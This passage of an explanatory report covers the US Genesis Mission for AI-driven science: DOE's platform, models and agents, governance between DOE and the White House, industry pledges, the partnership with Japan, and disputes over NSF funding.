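El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is faster than Frontier, but it mainly does classified weapons work.

DOE planned much larger AI machines in partnership with chip companies. In October 2025 it announced two for Argonne. Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, was due in the first half of 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, was to follow. ExecutiveGov also lists two additions at Oak Ridge: Lux, an AI system due in early 2026, and Discovery, due in 2028. Lawrence Berkeley expected Doudna, a successor to Perlmutter with at least ten times its scientific output, in late 2026.

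Those are DOE's planned dates. The department's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), a set of slides from late March, describes Equinox as part of an expansion still under way. The new machines' advertised speeds are not comparable with the speeds in the table; they look far higher partly because AI training can use less precise arithmetic than the standard test.

### ModCon's models and catalogue

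ModCon began with 16 teams, each building AI for one field, such as particle accelerators, the electricity grid or nuclear power. Prometheus was one of these teams long before it won its $60 million award. Other ModCon staff build tools that all the teams need. For instance, one group writes software that detects when new experimental data no longer match what a model learned, so that scientists can retrain the model.

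A laboratory's dataset is of little use to outsiders who don't know what its columns mean or which instrument produced it. ModCon therefore wants a "card" for everything on the platform. A data card records where a dataset came from and who may use it. A model card describes how developers trained and tested a model and where it fails. An agent card also lists the tools an agent can use and the permissions it needs.

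Court Corley, ModCon's deputy director, reports in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (2026) that the consortium had assembled about 350 model and agent cards by May 2026. The staff were also building a search tool that would read the cards and suggest how to combine models and agents for a given problem, but they had not yet added cards for data and computers.

The data are further behind. In late November, a year after the order, Darío Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to prepare datasets for AI. This is a serious limitation, because old experimental data are what DOE has that AI companies lack.

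### Language models and agents

The Model Access Gateway provides access to many language models through a single service. Some belong to companies, and others are open models that DOE runs on its own computers. Partners are contributing part of the access to the commercial models. In August 2026 DOE also invited applications for a programme to work with industry on building open-weight models for science. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers it learned in training) and run it independently.

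In late October the gateway offered a chat page, a basic tool for building agents, and a way for a team's own programs to send questions to the models. The American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes more advanced functions as "planned but not yet active", including data searches, model evaluations, and agents that carry out long workflows. However, the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the same functions as already available. The gateway's own page is more specific and probably the better guide.

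Department of Energy (DOE) teams had been running agents in other ways since the spring. DOE guidance for project teams covers several kinds of software for this. URSA plans research and carries it out step by step, MADA coordinates specialist agents for simulations, and Academy keeps agents running for long periods on different computers. The guidance advises teams to use as little autonomy as will solve the problem, and often an ordinary script is enough.

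### Automated laboratories

Trump's order also called for experiments that AI can direct, in which robots test a model's proposals and send the results back to it. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told GovCIO Media that the platform would run "closed, self-reinforcing loops" of this kind.

Some of the equipment already exists, including a system DOE commissioned at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in December 2025 for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. DOE called it "autonomous-capable", which doesn't specify how often it runs without people. Five laboratories are working on AI for X-ray and neutron facilities, where scientists study the structure of materials. Others want agents to help tune particle accelerators.

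These links were mostly still plans in the spring. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) lists the services available in May: logins, a data register, file transfers, remote computing jobs, language models and tools for tracking experiments on models. It does not list control of laboratory instruments. The National Science Foundation is building its own network of automated laboratories, so DOE does not have to provide all the automation itself.

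### One team's path through the platform

Suppose DOE has selected the battery chemist's $600,000 project, and her partner works at Oak Ridge. She begins by filling out a questionnaire about the resources her team needs. If DOE approves the team for the gateway, she follows the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* to apply for an account, register the project and approve each member. Her partner can log in with an Oak Ridge password, but the chemist has to create a new login because her university isn't on the accepted list.

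She can now use the language models, but she cannot use Frontier without computing time from Oak Ridge's supercomputing centre. In May the platform still required a separate account at each centre, and staff had to approve some users by hand. Corley's slides list both among the problems to fix before October, when ModCon expected more than 100 new teams.

Next she brings in twenty years of battery measurements. She can copy the files with Globus, a transfer service that, according to the Department of Energy's *Globus Reference Card* (2026), works with most of the platform's storage. In May, staff still set up each team's storage space manually. She also writes a data card. Before sending any of the data to a language model, she has to check that she is allowed to, because DOE warns that access to a model does not authorise a team to give it data.

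To rank 100,000 compounds, she needs a model that predicts numbers, not a chatbot. A coding assistant such as Claude Code or Codex could help her write the program that trains the model. DOE recommends that she let the assistant work only on a copy of her files and start it on a task that changes nothing, such as explaining the existing code. She could then allow one small change and check it before allowing more.

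The best 200 compounds go to a supercomputer for simulation. In April, a team from SLAC, DOE's accelerator laboratory in California, did something similar when it connected an AI assistant to the Perlmutter supercomputer and had the assistant submit calculations that predict a material's properties from quantum mechanics. If the chemist doesn't choose a machine, the American Science Cloud is designed to pick one for her, though it cannot divide a job between laboratories. She should also check on her jobs, because agents in the April tests sometimes mistook a stalled job for a running one.

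She makes and tests the best five compounds in her own laboratory because her account doesn't include a robotic one. DOE tells teams not to treat "model confidence or fluent prose" as evidence that an answer is correct, so she compares the predictions with her measurements and with her old method. ModCon also has a public leaderboard that compares models on fixed tasks, each with a shared dataset and a reference solution.

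Finally, she writes a model card and submits the model so others can reuse it. In May, the software could draft the card but not yet send it to the platform's catalogue.

ModCon held a workshop at Argonne on 14–16 October to help the award teams through these steps. Martynenko (2026) reports in *Mat3ra at the Genesis Mission Hackathon* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM took part. The aim was for each team to leave with "a strong starting point" for moving its work onto the platform, so many teams had barely begun the move.

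### Access for universities and other agencies

In August 2026, GovCIO Media reported that the first funding round gave 342 organisations access to the American Science Cloud. That is the number of institutions taking part in the 278 projects. The user guide restricts access to Phase I teams that DOE has approved for the gateway, so scientists don't get an account just because their institution is taking part.

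This is still a real expansion. In May only people at DOE laboratories could log in, and by the autumn a university team could.

Other agencies have weaker access to the platform. Trump told agencies taking part in the mission to use it for their challenges. But an epidemiologist at the Environmental Protection Agency who wanted to work on chronic disease would have to belong to an approved Phase I team, and DOE chose those teams before the chronic-disease challenge existed. Her agency could make a separate arrangement with a DOE laboratory, as Veterans Affairs did with Oak Ridge years before the mission. That would give her access to a supercomputer, but not yet to a shared national platform. On its Genesis website, DOE promises to "open parts" of the platform to qualified researchers and companies.

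### Sensitive data and security rules

The Department of Energy's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* describes a platform for open, restricted and classified work at all 17 national laboratories. The American Science Cloud team plans to keep these kinds of work apart in separate enclaves, which are groups of computers and storage with their own security rules. A user with permission for open climate data could not reach medical records in another enclave, even with the same login.

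The plan gave little detail about medical data. At a webinar in late 2025, someone asked how the cloud would protect records covered by HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy. According to the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*, the team answered that it would rate each computer for certain classes of data and check what each account may use. That would control who can open the records, but it wouldn't settle questions about consent or what a trained model might reveal.

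In the same webinar, the team promised secure workflows for data ranging from open to sensitive within the project's first 12 months. The late October user guide listed only the gateway for the new teams, and health agencies deciding whether to send records will need more than the gateway.

Trump also required "stringent" rules for outside users, including vetting, cybersecurity standards and compliance with export controls. A DOE-wide group was still working on the cybersecurity and vetting plan in late March 2026. DOE had already approved a general policy on generative AI, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five weeks after the order.

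Agents create a separate security problem because they can act with a scientist's permissions. An agent allowed to delete old simulation files might delete the only copy of an experiment's data. In its guidance, DOE asks each team to write down what its agent may read, change and run, and what it must never touch. ModCon is also building agents that attack a team's model to find weaknesses and others that defend it.

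### What the tests measured

The most detailed public results come from ModCon's own tests, most of them at an April 2026 workshop with more than 180 participants. Corley reported the times below.

| Task | Computer or service | Time | Time by the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model to recognise handwritten digits, from one typed request | Polaris | Under 2 minutes | Not given |
| Run a training job with a program that an agent had moved from Frontier | Polaris | 55 minutes | Not given |
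| Put 95 files of critical-minerals data into a searchable catalogue | Data service | Under 2 hours | Not given |
| Connect an AI assistant to materials simulations | Perlmutter | About 2 hours | Not given |
| Process 1.4 billion tokens with an open language model | 2,048 Aurora nodes | 35 minutes | Not given |

None of these is a measured speed-up, because the last column is empty. The agent saved a great deal of time if an expert would have needed two days to move the program to Polaris, but it saved only labour if an expert could have done it in 50 minutes.

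The tests are better evidence that the connections work. Training a model on handwritten digits is a beginner's exercise, and here it took 14.3 seconds on one chip. An agent wrote the program, moved the files, submitted the job and reported the result without help, which was new. In the test with the program from Frontier, the agent also fixed six errors on its own. This automation would help a scientist who has never used a supercomputer more than it would help an expert.

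The Aurora result measures capacity and works out to about 670,000 tokens a second on roughly a fifth of the machine. At that rate, DOE could run a very large collection of scientific papers through a language model in an afternoon. Measuring the model's comprehension of them would require a different test.

Gil told Congress in December 2025 that AI models could be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. A single calculation can speed up that much, particularly when an AI model replaces a slow simulation, but a project also involves other work. If simulation takes up a tenth of a year-long project and becomes 1,000 times faster, the project still takes almost 11 months.

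The test on nuclear licensing documents did have a baseline, the time people normally need to write a draft, but it measured Everstar's software, not the shared platform.

### Progress against the order's deadlines

| Deadline | What Trump required of DOE | Public evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing available to the mission | Slides from late March name the laboratories supplying computers and networks |
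| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add other organisations' data | About 350 model and agent cards by May, with data cards to follow |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories | Awards for robotics projects in December 2025 |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version on one challenge | Tests in April, public launch in July |

The evidence in the first three rows is indirect. Trump did not require DOE to publish its lists or its review, so DOE may have finished them on time without announcing it.

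DOE has a good case that it met the August deadline. Trump had asked only that it "seek to demonstrate" an "initial operating capability" for one challenge. In April the Prometheus team's agents searched the platform's catalogue, queried its AI models and recorded their actions, all for the nuclear-power challenge. Another team loaded data on critical minerals.

That was a modest requirement compared with the six-part system in the order. DOE's descriptions differ on how much of that system exists. In September DOE wrote that the mission "is building" the platform, while DOE's *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls the result "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". The American Science Cloud team's website describes scientists using "early prototypes", which is closer to the evidence.

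The first yearly report Trump asked for was due by 24 November 2026 and was also to cover how well the platform worked and who was using it. The report goes to the president, and the order does not require DOE to make it public.

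## How the Energy Department and the White House run the effort

President Trump divided responsibility for the Genesis Mission between two officials in Executive Order 14363. Energy Secretary Chris Wright builds the shared platform, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, brings in the other agencies. Neither official controls another agency's budget.

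### What each official has to do

The table summarises the order as published in the Federal Register. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the White House body through which agencies coordinate science policy.

| Who | Main duties | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Secretary | Run the mission within DOE, operate the platform, draft the list of challenges and update it yearly, set terms for outside partners | No authority over other agencies |
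| Kratsios | Provide "general leadership", issue guidance, expand the list of challenges, look for foreign partners | Can coordinate agencies' spending but not direct it |
| NSTC | Bring agencies together to propose challenges, find useful data and avoid duplicate work | No money of its own for the mission |
| Participating agencies | Use the platform for research on the challenges | Only as far as their budgets, missions and the law allow |

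The order gives Wright firmer instructions than Kratsios. Wright "shall establish and operate" the platform, while Kratsios is to "assist participating agencies in aligning" their programmes with the mission. Kratsios convenes "relevant and interested agencies", so an agency can probably decline to take part. The order also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact.

A later president could cancel the Genesis Mission by signing an order. Darío Gil, who directs the mission at the Energy Department, told Axios that he wants Congress to write it into law.

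### Why DOE and the White House both claim to lead

On launch day, DOE called the mission "a historic national effort led by the Department of Energy", in a statement quoted in Rigzone's *Trump Issues EO to Launch DOE Led Genesis Mission*. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) gave Kratsios's position the narrower task of leading coordination with agencies such as NSF and NIH. By July 2026, the White House was describing the mission as "led by the White House" and the platform as "DOE-built".

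Both claims have a basis in the order, which gives Kratsios general leadership and DOE most of the practical work. The change in emphasis probably also reflects the mission's growth. In July, the Department of War and NIH accounted for almost three-quarters of the money agencies had itemised, and describing their programmes as led by DOE would have been odd.

### Darío Gil's two jobs

Gil spent more than two decades at IBM and finished as director of research, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*. In November 2025, Wright appointed him to direct the mission, using a clause in the order that lets the secretary put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations.

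Gil is also DOE's under secretary for science, responsible for the department's research in computing, physics, fusion, materials and biology. He can direct laboratories and programme offices without persuading another official, which helps the mission move quickly. But he is responsible for other research that may compete with the mission for money or staff.

His authority covers only DOE, so he cannot give orders to NIH or NASA. Even within the department, the nuclear weapons agency NNSA is handling its security challenges "through a separate mechanism", according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

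### Who controls the challenges, the computers and the money

DOE and the White House share control of the challenges. Wright had until 23 January 2026 to propose a list, and Kratsios then had 30 days to review it and work with other agencies to expand it. The expanded list came out on 22 July, about five months later than this schedule seems to allow.

DOE controls the platform and decides which teams get accounts. Wright is responsible for the platform's security and for vetting users. Kratsios can encourage an agency to use the platform but cannot give that agency supercomputer time.

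Each agency controls its own money. NSF chose its 20 automated laboratories, DOE chose its 278 projects, and NIH awards its own grants. Kratsios announced the $5 billion on behalf of all the agencies, but he could not move money between them, for example from the Department of War to childhood cancer research.

The White House has more influence over spending through its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget request and releases appropriated funds to agencies. The order preserves those powers. If Kratsios wanted NASA to spend more on the mission, he would do best to persuade OMB to include the increase in the next budget request, and Congress would still have to agree.

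### If two agencies disagreed about the asthma study

In its July release, the White House listed what each of the four agencies would contribute but did not name a lead. That leaves unclear who would decide if, for example, DOE wanted to copy children's health records to Oak Ridge for the asthma study described earlier and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused because the records contained home addresses. GovCon Wire describes HHS as leading the health work, but that would not give HHS command of DOE's staff or computers.

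The order has no procedure for settling such a dispute. Kratsios could bring the two departments together through the NSTC and issue guidance, but he could not take over HHS's legal responsibility for the records. If the two secretaries still disagreed, they could take the matter to the president, but the president could not waive the privacy laws. In practice, each department would have a veto, HHS over the records and DOE over the computers.

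Agencies normally settle these questions in writing before they start. A data-use agreement would specify which records DOE's staff could see, for what purpose, and when they had to delete them. The order calls for standard data-use agreements only with partners outside the government. For federal data, Trump told Kratsios to develop "a process and resourcing plan" with the agencies.

Agencies would need a separate agreement to transfer money. If HHS wanted $2 million of work from Oak Ridge, it could pay DOE under the Economy Act, a law that allows one agency to buy services from another. DOE could use the money only for purposes that Congress had approved for HHS, and only before HHS's deadline for spending it. Without such an agreement, each agency would pay for its own part. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut its water monitoring to save money, DOE could not make it continue,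 and a study that relied on the monitoring would have a gap in its data.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

Companies and other outside organisations take part mainly through the Genesis Mission Consortium. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, runs the consortium for DOE through an intermediary called TechWerx. RTI's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* lists the institute's duties, which include arranging partnerships and agreements, handling subawards and organising working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics.

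According to the Department of Energy (2026), the consortium's members in July were all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. The department was only then opening the consortium to universities, although they lead 60 percent of the 278 projects. MeriTalk reports that House members asked Gil in December 2025 whether the mission would have a diverse range of partners.

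The members had pledged more than $800 million by the July summit. DOE said the pledges include computing time, cloud services, access to AI models, expert help and direct funding, but did not say what share was cash.

Google and IBM announced their own parts, which come to as much as $90 million, or about 11 percent of the total:

- Google pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Kohli and Narain (2026), in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, promise the winning teams access to Google's scientific AI, including AlphaFold 3 for predicting the structure of proteins and WeatherNext for forecasting. Tens of thousands of laboratory staff will also get a year of Gemini for Government, Google's AI service for federal agencies.
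- IBM pledged quantum computing time worth "up to the equivalent of $50 million" over five years, for the national laboratories and their collaborators. The pledge includes technical help in connecting the quantum machines to the laboratories' supercomputers.

### What donated computing is worth

Neither company explained how it arrived at its figure, and DOE did not explain how it valued the $800 million. These amounts could vary greatly depending on the method used. ERP Today's *Google Launches Gemini for Government, Supporting DOE Labs on Genesis Mission* lists the federal agency price of Gemini for Government as 47 cents a year.

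Suppose a company gives 30,000 people access to an AI service for a year. The first two prices below are invented, and the third is Google's 47 cents, taken as the price per person.

| Basis for the value | Price per person per year | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial price | $360 | $10.8 million |
| What it costs the company to provide | $60 | $1.8 million |
| Special federal price | $0.47 | $14,100 |

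All three are defensible ways to value the gift, but they measure different things. The commercial price shows what the gift might be worth to a laboratory that would have bought the service anyway. The company's cost shows what it gave up, and the federal price shows how much the government saved. A press release is most likely to use the commercial price, which is the largest.

The 47-cent price does not make Google's whole $40 million pledge illusory, because the pledge also includes tokens and cloud credits. IBM values the quantum time it is offering at up to $50 million, so its contribution would be worth $25 million by that measure if the laboratories used only half of the time.

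The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* lets companies contribute in kind to the projects DOE funds, but requires that contributions be verifiable when the team applies and normally come from non-federal sources. These rules apply to project awards, not to the Consortium's pledges. DOE did not say in its July release whether the $800 million included the $200 million that companies had promised to Prometheus, the nuclear reactor project.

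### When a donor also wins an award

Companies have commercial reasons to be generous. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, who described the arrangement as an investment after which "the revenue will flow". Sengupta is an informed outsider, since Thoughtworks was not part of the mission, but his view fits the terms of Google's offer. After a year of free Gemini, laboratories that have built their work around it will have to pay for it or switch.

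IBM is the clearest case of overlapping interests. DOE selected IBM to lead a Phase I project on the same day the company announced its pledge. The team will build an AI assistant that searches the scientific literature for practical problems that known quantum algorithms could solve, and human experts will check its suggestions. A good result would be useful to science and would give people more reasons to buy IBM's quantum computers.

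The government also has a financial interest. In May 2026 the Trump administration decided to take $2 billion in equity stakes in nine quantum computing companies, with half of the money going to IBM, according to Reuters' *IBM to Invest $10 Billion for Large-Scale Quantum Computer by 2029* (2026). Gil used to run IBM's research division. Federal ethics law bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances, and other rules generally restrict their work on matters involving a recent employer. IBM did not say in its announcement whether Gil had any part in the selection or the pledge.

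None of this shows that DOE favoured IBM. The award is worth at most $750,000, less than a sixtieth of what IBM offered, so it would be a poor return on the gift. Future sales to the laboratories give IBM a much stronger incentive.

DOE's main safeguard for the awards was using reviewers with no personal stake, and it advertised publicly for them. Lockwood considers the advertising highly unusual and suspects that so many scientists had joined proposals that DOE was short of neutral experts.

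A team's resources were one of the official review criteria, so a company that brought free computing to a project could legitimately improve the team's score. Giving credit for a separate gift to the Consortium would be harder to justify. The order requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit" and calls for policies on intellectual property, data access and security, but it has no specific rule to keep gifts separate from awards. DOE could reduce suspicion by publishing what each donor gave and which awards it received.

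Consortium members may also have an advantage before anyone reviews their applications. DOE's slides list "strengthening collaborative responses to funding opportunities" among the Consortium's tasks. RTI calls itself a neutral intermediary, but treating members equally does little for a small company or university that hasn't joined.

### The partnership with Japan

The order makes Kratsios responsible for identifying foreign partners, but DOE signed the agreement with Japan after months of work with OSTP and two Japanese ministries. Each country's planned $500 million averages $100 million a year over five years, or about $9 million a year for each of the 11 joint teams. The teams probably won't receive all of it in cash, because Gil said the sum reflected computing, data, facilities and expertise, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission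 efforts* (2026).

Twelve Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions are taking part. Early plans include robotic laboratories and work on particle accelerators. DOE says the teams will be able to use Japan's Fugaku supercomputer as well as American machines.

When the two governments announced the partnership in June, they were still negotiating how to handle and share important data. Their statement of intent says researchers from each country can get the same permissions in the other as domestic researchers. DOE will have to reconcile this with the order's strict rules on vetting and export controls. For example, a Japanese physicist might qualify for open fusion data on the same terms as an American colleague, but neither could see weapons data without further clearance.

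Gil expected to announce more countries later in 2026. He said they would be strong American allies that shared US values on scientific integrity and democracy.

### What DOE must report each year

Wright must send the president the yearly report through Kratsios and the director of OMB. The report must cover the platform, its users and research results, and how far the laboratories and other partners have connected their computers, data and facilities. It must also describe what partnerships with companies have produced and any new powers or help from other agencies that the mission needs.

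The order does not require a measure of productivity, so Wright could cover every required subject fully without estimating whether American science had become more productive. He would also be reporting on his own department's work, and the report would go first to a co-leader of the mission and to the president's budget director.

### How anyone would know that productivity had doubled

Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. To measure that growth, DOE would need to define what counts as a result, then estimate how many results the country produced in 2025 and how much they cost.

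The White House wants to double research output and DOE wants to double productivity, so they could disagree about whether the effort succeeded even if they used the same numbers. Suppose the country spent $100 billion on research in 2025 and got 1,000 useful results, then spent $125 billion in 2035, adjusted for inflation, and got 2,000. Output would have doubled, but productivity would have risen by only 60 percent, from 10 results per billion dollars to 16.

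Donated computing also affects the productivity estimate. If companies had also given $35 billion in free AI services in 2035, the true cost would be $160 billion, and productivity would have risen by only 25 percent. An evaluator who left out the donations would credit the mission for resources that someone else had paid for.

Measuring the results is even harder. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) invited more than 400 leaders from universities and philanthropies to a summit, where some sessions covered research productivity. DOE's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records a strong consensus that paper and citation counts are poor measures of it. AI makes papers easier to write, so a laboratory could double its publications without learning anything more.

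Participants preferred to measure impact, such as new technology that people use, validated scientific models, or progress on the mission's challenges. They estimated that a discovery now takes around 20 years to have an impact. A discovery made in 2030 would therefore have its impact around 2050, long after DOE's deadline in late 2035. Even if AI halved the delay, the impact would come around 2040. Some participants also wanted "fuzzy" metrics, which researchers would find harder to game. Such metrics may be good for science, but they can't show that something has doubled.

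In an April 2026 interview, Gil offered a different test, whether the mission produces 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. According to the Potomac Officers Club, scientists took 50 years to catalogue 200,000 protein structures, and AlphaFold then predicted 200 million in two years. Gil's test has a usable number and deadline, which the doubling goal lacks. But someone would still have to decide which advances were comparable, and DOE would have an obvious interest in counting generously.

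Individual tasks are much easier to measure. A materials scientist at the National Laboratory of the Rockies told Google that Gemini had cut the time to calibrate a microscope from more than 90 minutes to about 13. If he calibrated it once in an eight-hour day, his time left for experiments would rise from about 390 minutes to 467, or 20 percent. That gain is real and has a clear baseline, but it is much smaller than a doubling of the laboratory's discoveries. The Phase I projects should produce many such comparisons, though the teams making them will be competing for larger awards.

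DOE could also compare teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly lost. The two groups should have been similar at the start, so a large difference after five years would be good evidence that the mission had helped. Many losing teams will use commercial AI anyway, so if they did just as well, the gains would have come from AI in general rather than from Genesis.

Independent scientists would need to judge the results in each field, and DOE has fewer advisers for this than it used to. In 2025 it replaced six specialist committees with a single panel of 22 people. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports that only eight of them had served on the old committees, and none had served on the committees for nuclear science or for biological and environmental research. Former advisers doubted that the panel had enough expertise to write rigorous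 long-range plans. The panel would have at least as much trouble judging whether discovery had doubled in fields as different as particle physics and soil science.

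## Where the money comes from and whether other research pays for it

Each agency pays for its part of the Genesis Mission from the budget Congress gives it for ordinary work, rather than from a single appropriation for the whole mission. A grant for an automated laboratory can therefore come out of the same account as a grant for chemistry or archaeology. Unless Congress adds money for the mission, an agency that spends more on Genesis has to spend less on something else.

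Agencies have this freedom because Congress usually appropriates research money in large sums. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the National Science Foundation (NSF) has one main research account, and Congress normally puts its instructions for particular programmes in a statement that accompanies the law. Agencies generally face political pressure to follow these instructions but are not legally required to.

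The same document puts the annual budget of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) at about $8 million, with 33 staff. That would cover less than 0.2 percent of the $5 billion announced by Michael Kratsios, who heads the office.

The amount Congress provided for the mission in fiscal year 2026 is unclear. One account puts it at about $300 million, close to the $293.76 million that the Department of Energy (DOE) offered in its call for proposals. But DOE's offer included money from earlier years as well as 2026, and it did not cover the shared platform or other agencies' work.

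### What Congress may provide for 2027

For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested a larger and more visible sum, reported as $1 billion for the mission or $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. The two figures probably overlap. The administration reportedly planned to take the $1.2 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law, which Congress had passed for other purposes.

Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion budget for the office. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, or 39 percent of the rejected amount.

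The Senate figure is a ceiling and doesn't necessarily bring extra money. It may only limit how much the three offices can spend on Genesis from their ordinary budgets, which would also protect their other research. DOE's 13 Phase II awards would cost about $73 million a year if DOE pays them in equal instalments, leaving almost $395 million under the ceiling for the platform, new competitions and everything else.

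By early December Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for DOE. The department was funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Another stopgap would keep most existing work going, but these laws usually stop agencies from starting new programmes. That could delay some of the $1.3 billion that the Department of War planned to put into the mission in 2027.

Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". By then, companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other help. That is more than five times the Senate ceiling, but most of the help can't be used to pay graduate students or buy microscopes.

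### What a law on the mission would change

Gil also wants Congress to write the mission into law. In November, he said a ten-year effort could not reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own". He had been giving demonstrations and technical help to committees in both chambers, but the mission was still based on President Trump's order.

A law could make the mission harder for a later president to cancel and establish who settles disputes between agencies, but it would not necessarily provide any money. Congress often passes an *authorisation*, which creates a programme and sets how much lawmakers may later spend on it, and then appropriates much less.

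In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, less than half. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, argues that NSF paid for the new work in the act by cutting its older programmes. Widder has spent much of his career advocating for NSF, so he is not neutral, but the budget figures support his argument. If Congress authorised Genesis without funding it, DOE could face the same pressure to cut its other research.

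### The cuts at the science foundation

The accusation that Genesis takes money from other science is based mainly on what happened at NSF in 2026. On 18 June, managers in one unit of its mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned that their budget for the year was $78 million, or 30 percent, below the 2025 level of $260 million. They had less than four months left in the budget year to absorb the cut.

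The memo, which *Science* obtained, told them to withdraw award recommendations already in the queue. It added, "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects). NSF made comparable cuts in many other units and took $200 million from biology, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *Eos*. Widder says the cuts were usually 20 to 30 percent or more, across hundreds of programmes.

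Congress had not cut NSF's research account that year. It provided $7,176.5 million, exactly the same as in 2024. Widder compared how NSF divided the money in the two years:

| Part of NSF's research account | Change from FY2024 to FY2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole account | None |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | Up 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million |
| Six older research directorates together | Down 16 percent, or $860 million |
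| Social sciences | Down 40 percent |
| Biology | Down 27 percent |
| Geosciences | Down 22 percent |
| Engineering | Down 17 percent |

Congress had told NSF that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level. That limit would have allowed a combined cut of about $270 million to the six older directorates, but they lost roughly $590 million more than that.

The technology directorate gained $283 million, only a third of what the other directorates lost. Most of the rest went to agency-wide activities, support costs and polar research. None of these budget lines is called Genesis.

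### Whether NSF withheld the money for Genesis

*Nature* reported on 20 August that NSF had moved $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account, where its core programmes could not use it (summarised in detail in China Science Daily by 文, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*). An unnamed NSF employee said most of the money was for a project called Grand Research Challenges, which would support fields such as advanced materials and AI. An NSF spokesperson did not answer directly when asked about the withheld money.

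The reported amount later rose, either because the amount itself grew or because reporters found more of it. In October the New York Times put it at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

Several NSF programmes have similar aims or similar price tags, which has made the dispute hard to follow.

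| Programme | Amount | Purpose | Reported link to the withheld money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Research Challenges | Most of the $1 billion | Advanced materials, AI and other fields | An unnamed NSF employee described it to *Nature* |
| X-Labs | $1.5 billion | Independent research teams, at $10 million to $50 million a year each | Unnamed sources told *Science* they suspected it |
| August funding calls | Over $1.5 billion | Foundational research across the sciences | None |
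| NSF's July contributions to Genesis | Up to $563 million | Automated laboratories and data | None |

The best evidence therefore points to Grand Research Challenges. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) also names that project as the reason for withholding the $1 billion. Earlier, people who had seen the cuts but not where the money went suspected X-Labs. Their guess was reasonable, since the 2026 budget contained nothing for X-Labs and NSF was expanding the programme anyway. Both explanations could be partly right, because NSF has not published how it is paying for either one.

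Grand Research Challenges may still be connected to Genesis. Both cover AI and materials, and both reflect OSTP's preference for large national goals. The White House could even have counted the project in its $5 billion. That would account for most of the unexplained $1.3 billion, but other sums would fit just as well.

NSF may still spend the withheld money on ordinary grants. It has two years to use each appropriation, so it has until September 2027 to use the 2026 money, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). But Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the magazine that NSF has traditionally committed its money in the first year.

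### Kratsios at the House hearing

Kratsios could have cleared up part of this on the morning of 22 July, when the House Science Committee questioned him little more than an hour after the Genesis summit began. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked where nearly $1 billion of NSF's money had gone and whether any of the $5 billion came from NSF's appropriation.

He replied, "I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF", according to a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2026) sent him two weeks later. At least part of the answer was already public, because NSF had announced contributions to Genesis, which had to come from its appropriations. He did not address the harder question of whether the $5 billion also included the withheld money.

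Democrats also asked whether the White House was choosing NSF's grants. Lofgren showed a chart of NSF's funding process with a note that coordination with the White House and DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, took place "outside of workflow". Kratsios said the White House did not help decide which proposals won, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). When Representative George Whitesides asked about groups of grants, Kratsios said he did not know what that meant.

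His denial and the Democrats' main accusation could both be true. If OSTP persuaded NSF to set aside $1 billion before reviewers saw any proposals, nobody at the White House would have rejected a particular chemist's proposal, but chemists would still have less money. The Democrats' evidence is also limited, because the chart shows that officials planned to coordinate but not what they decided, and the committee's Democrats have kept other documents and their sources confidential.

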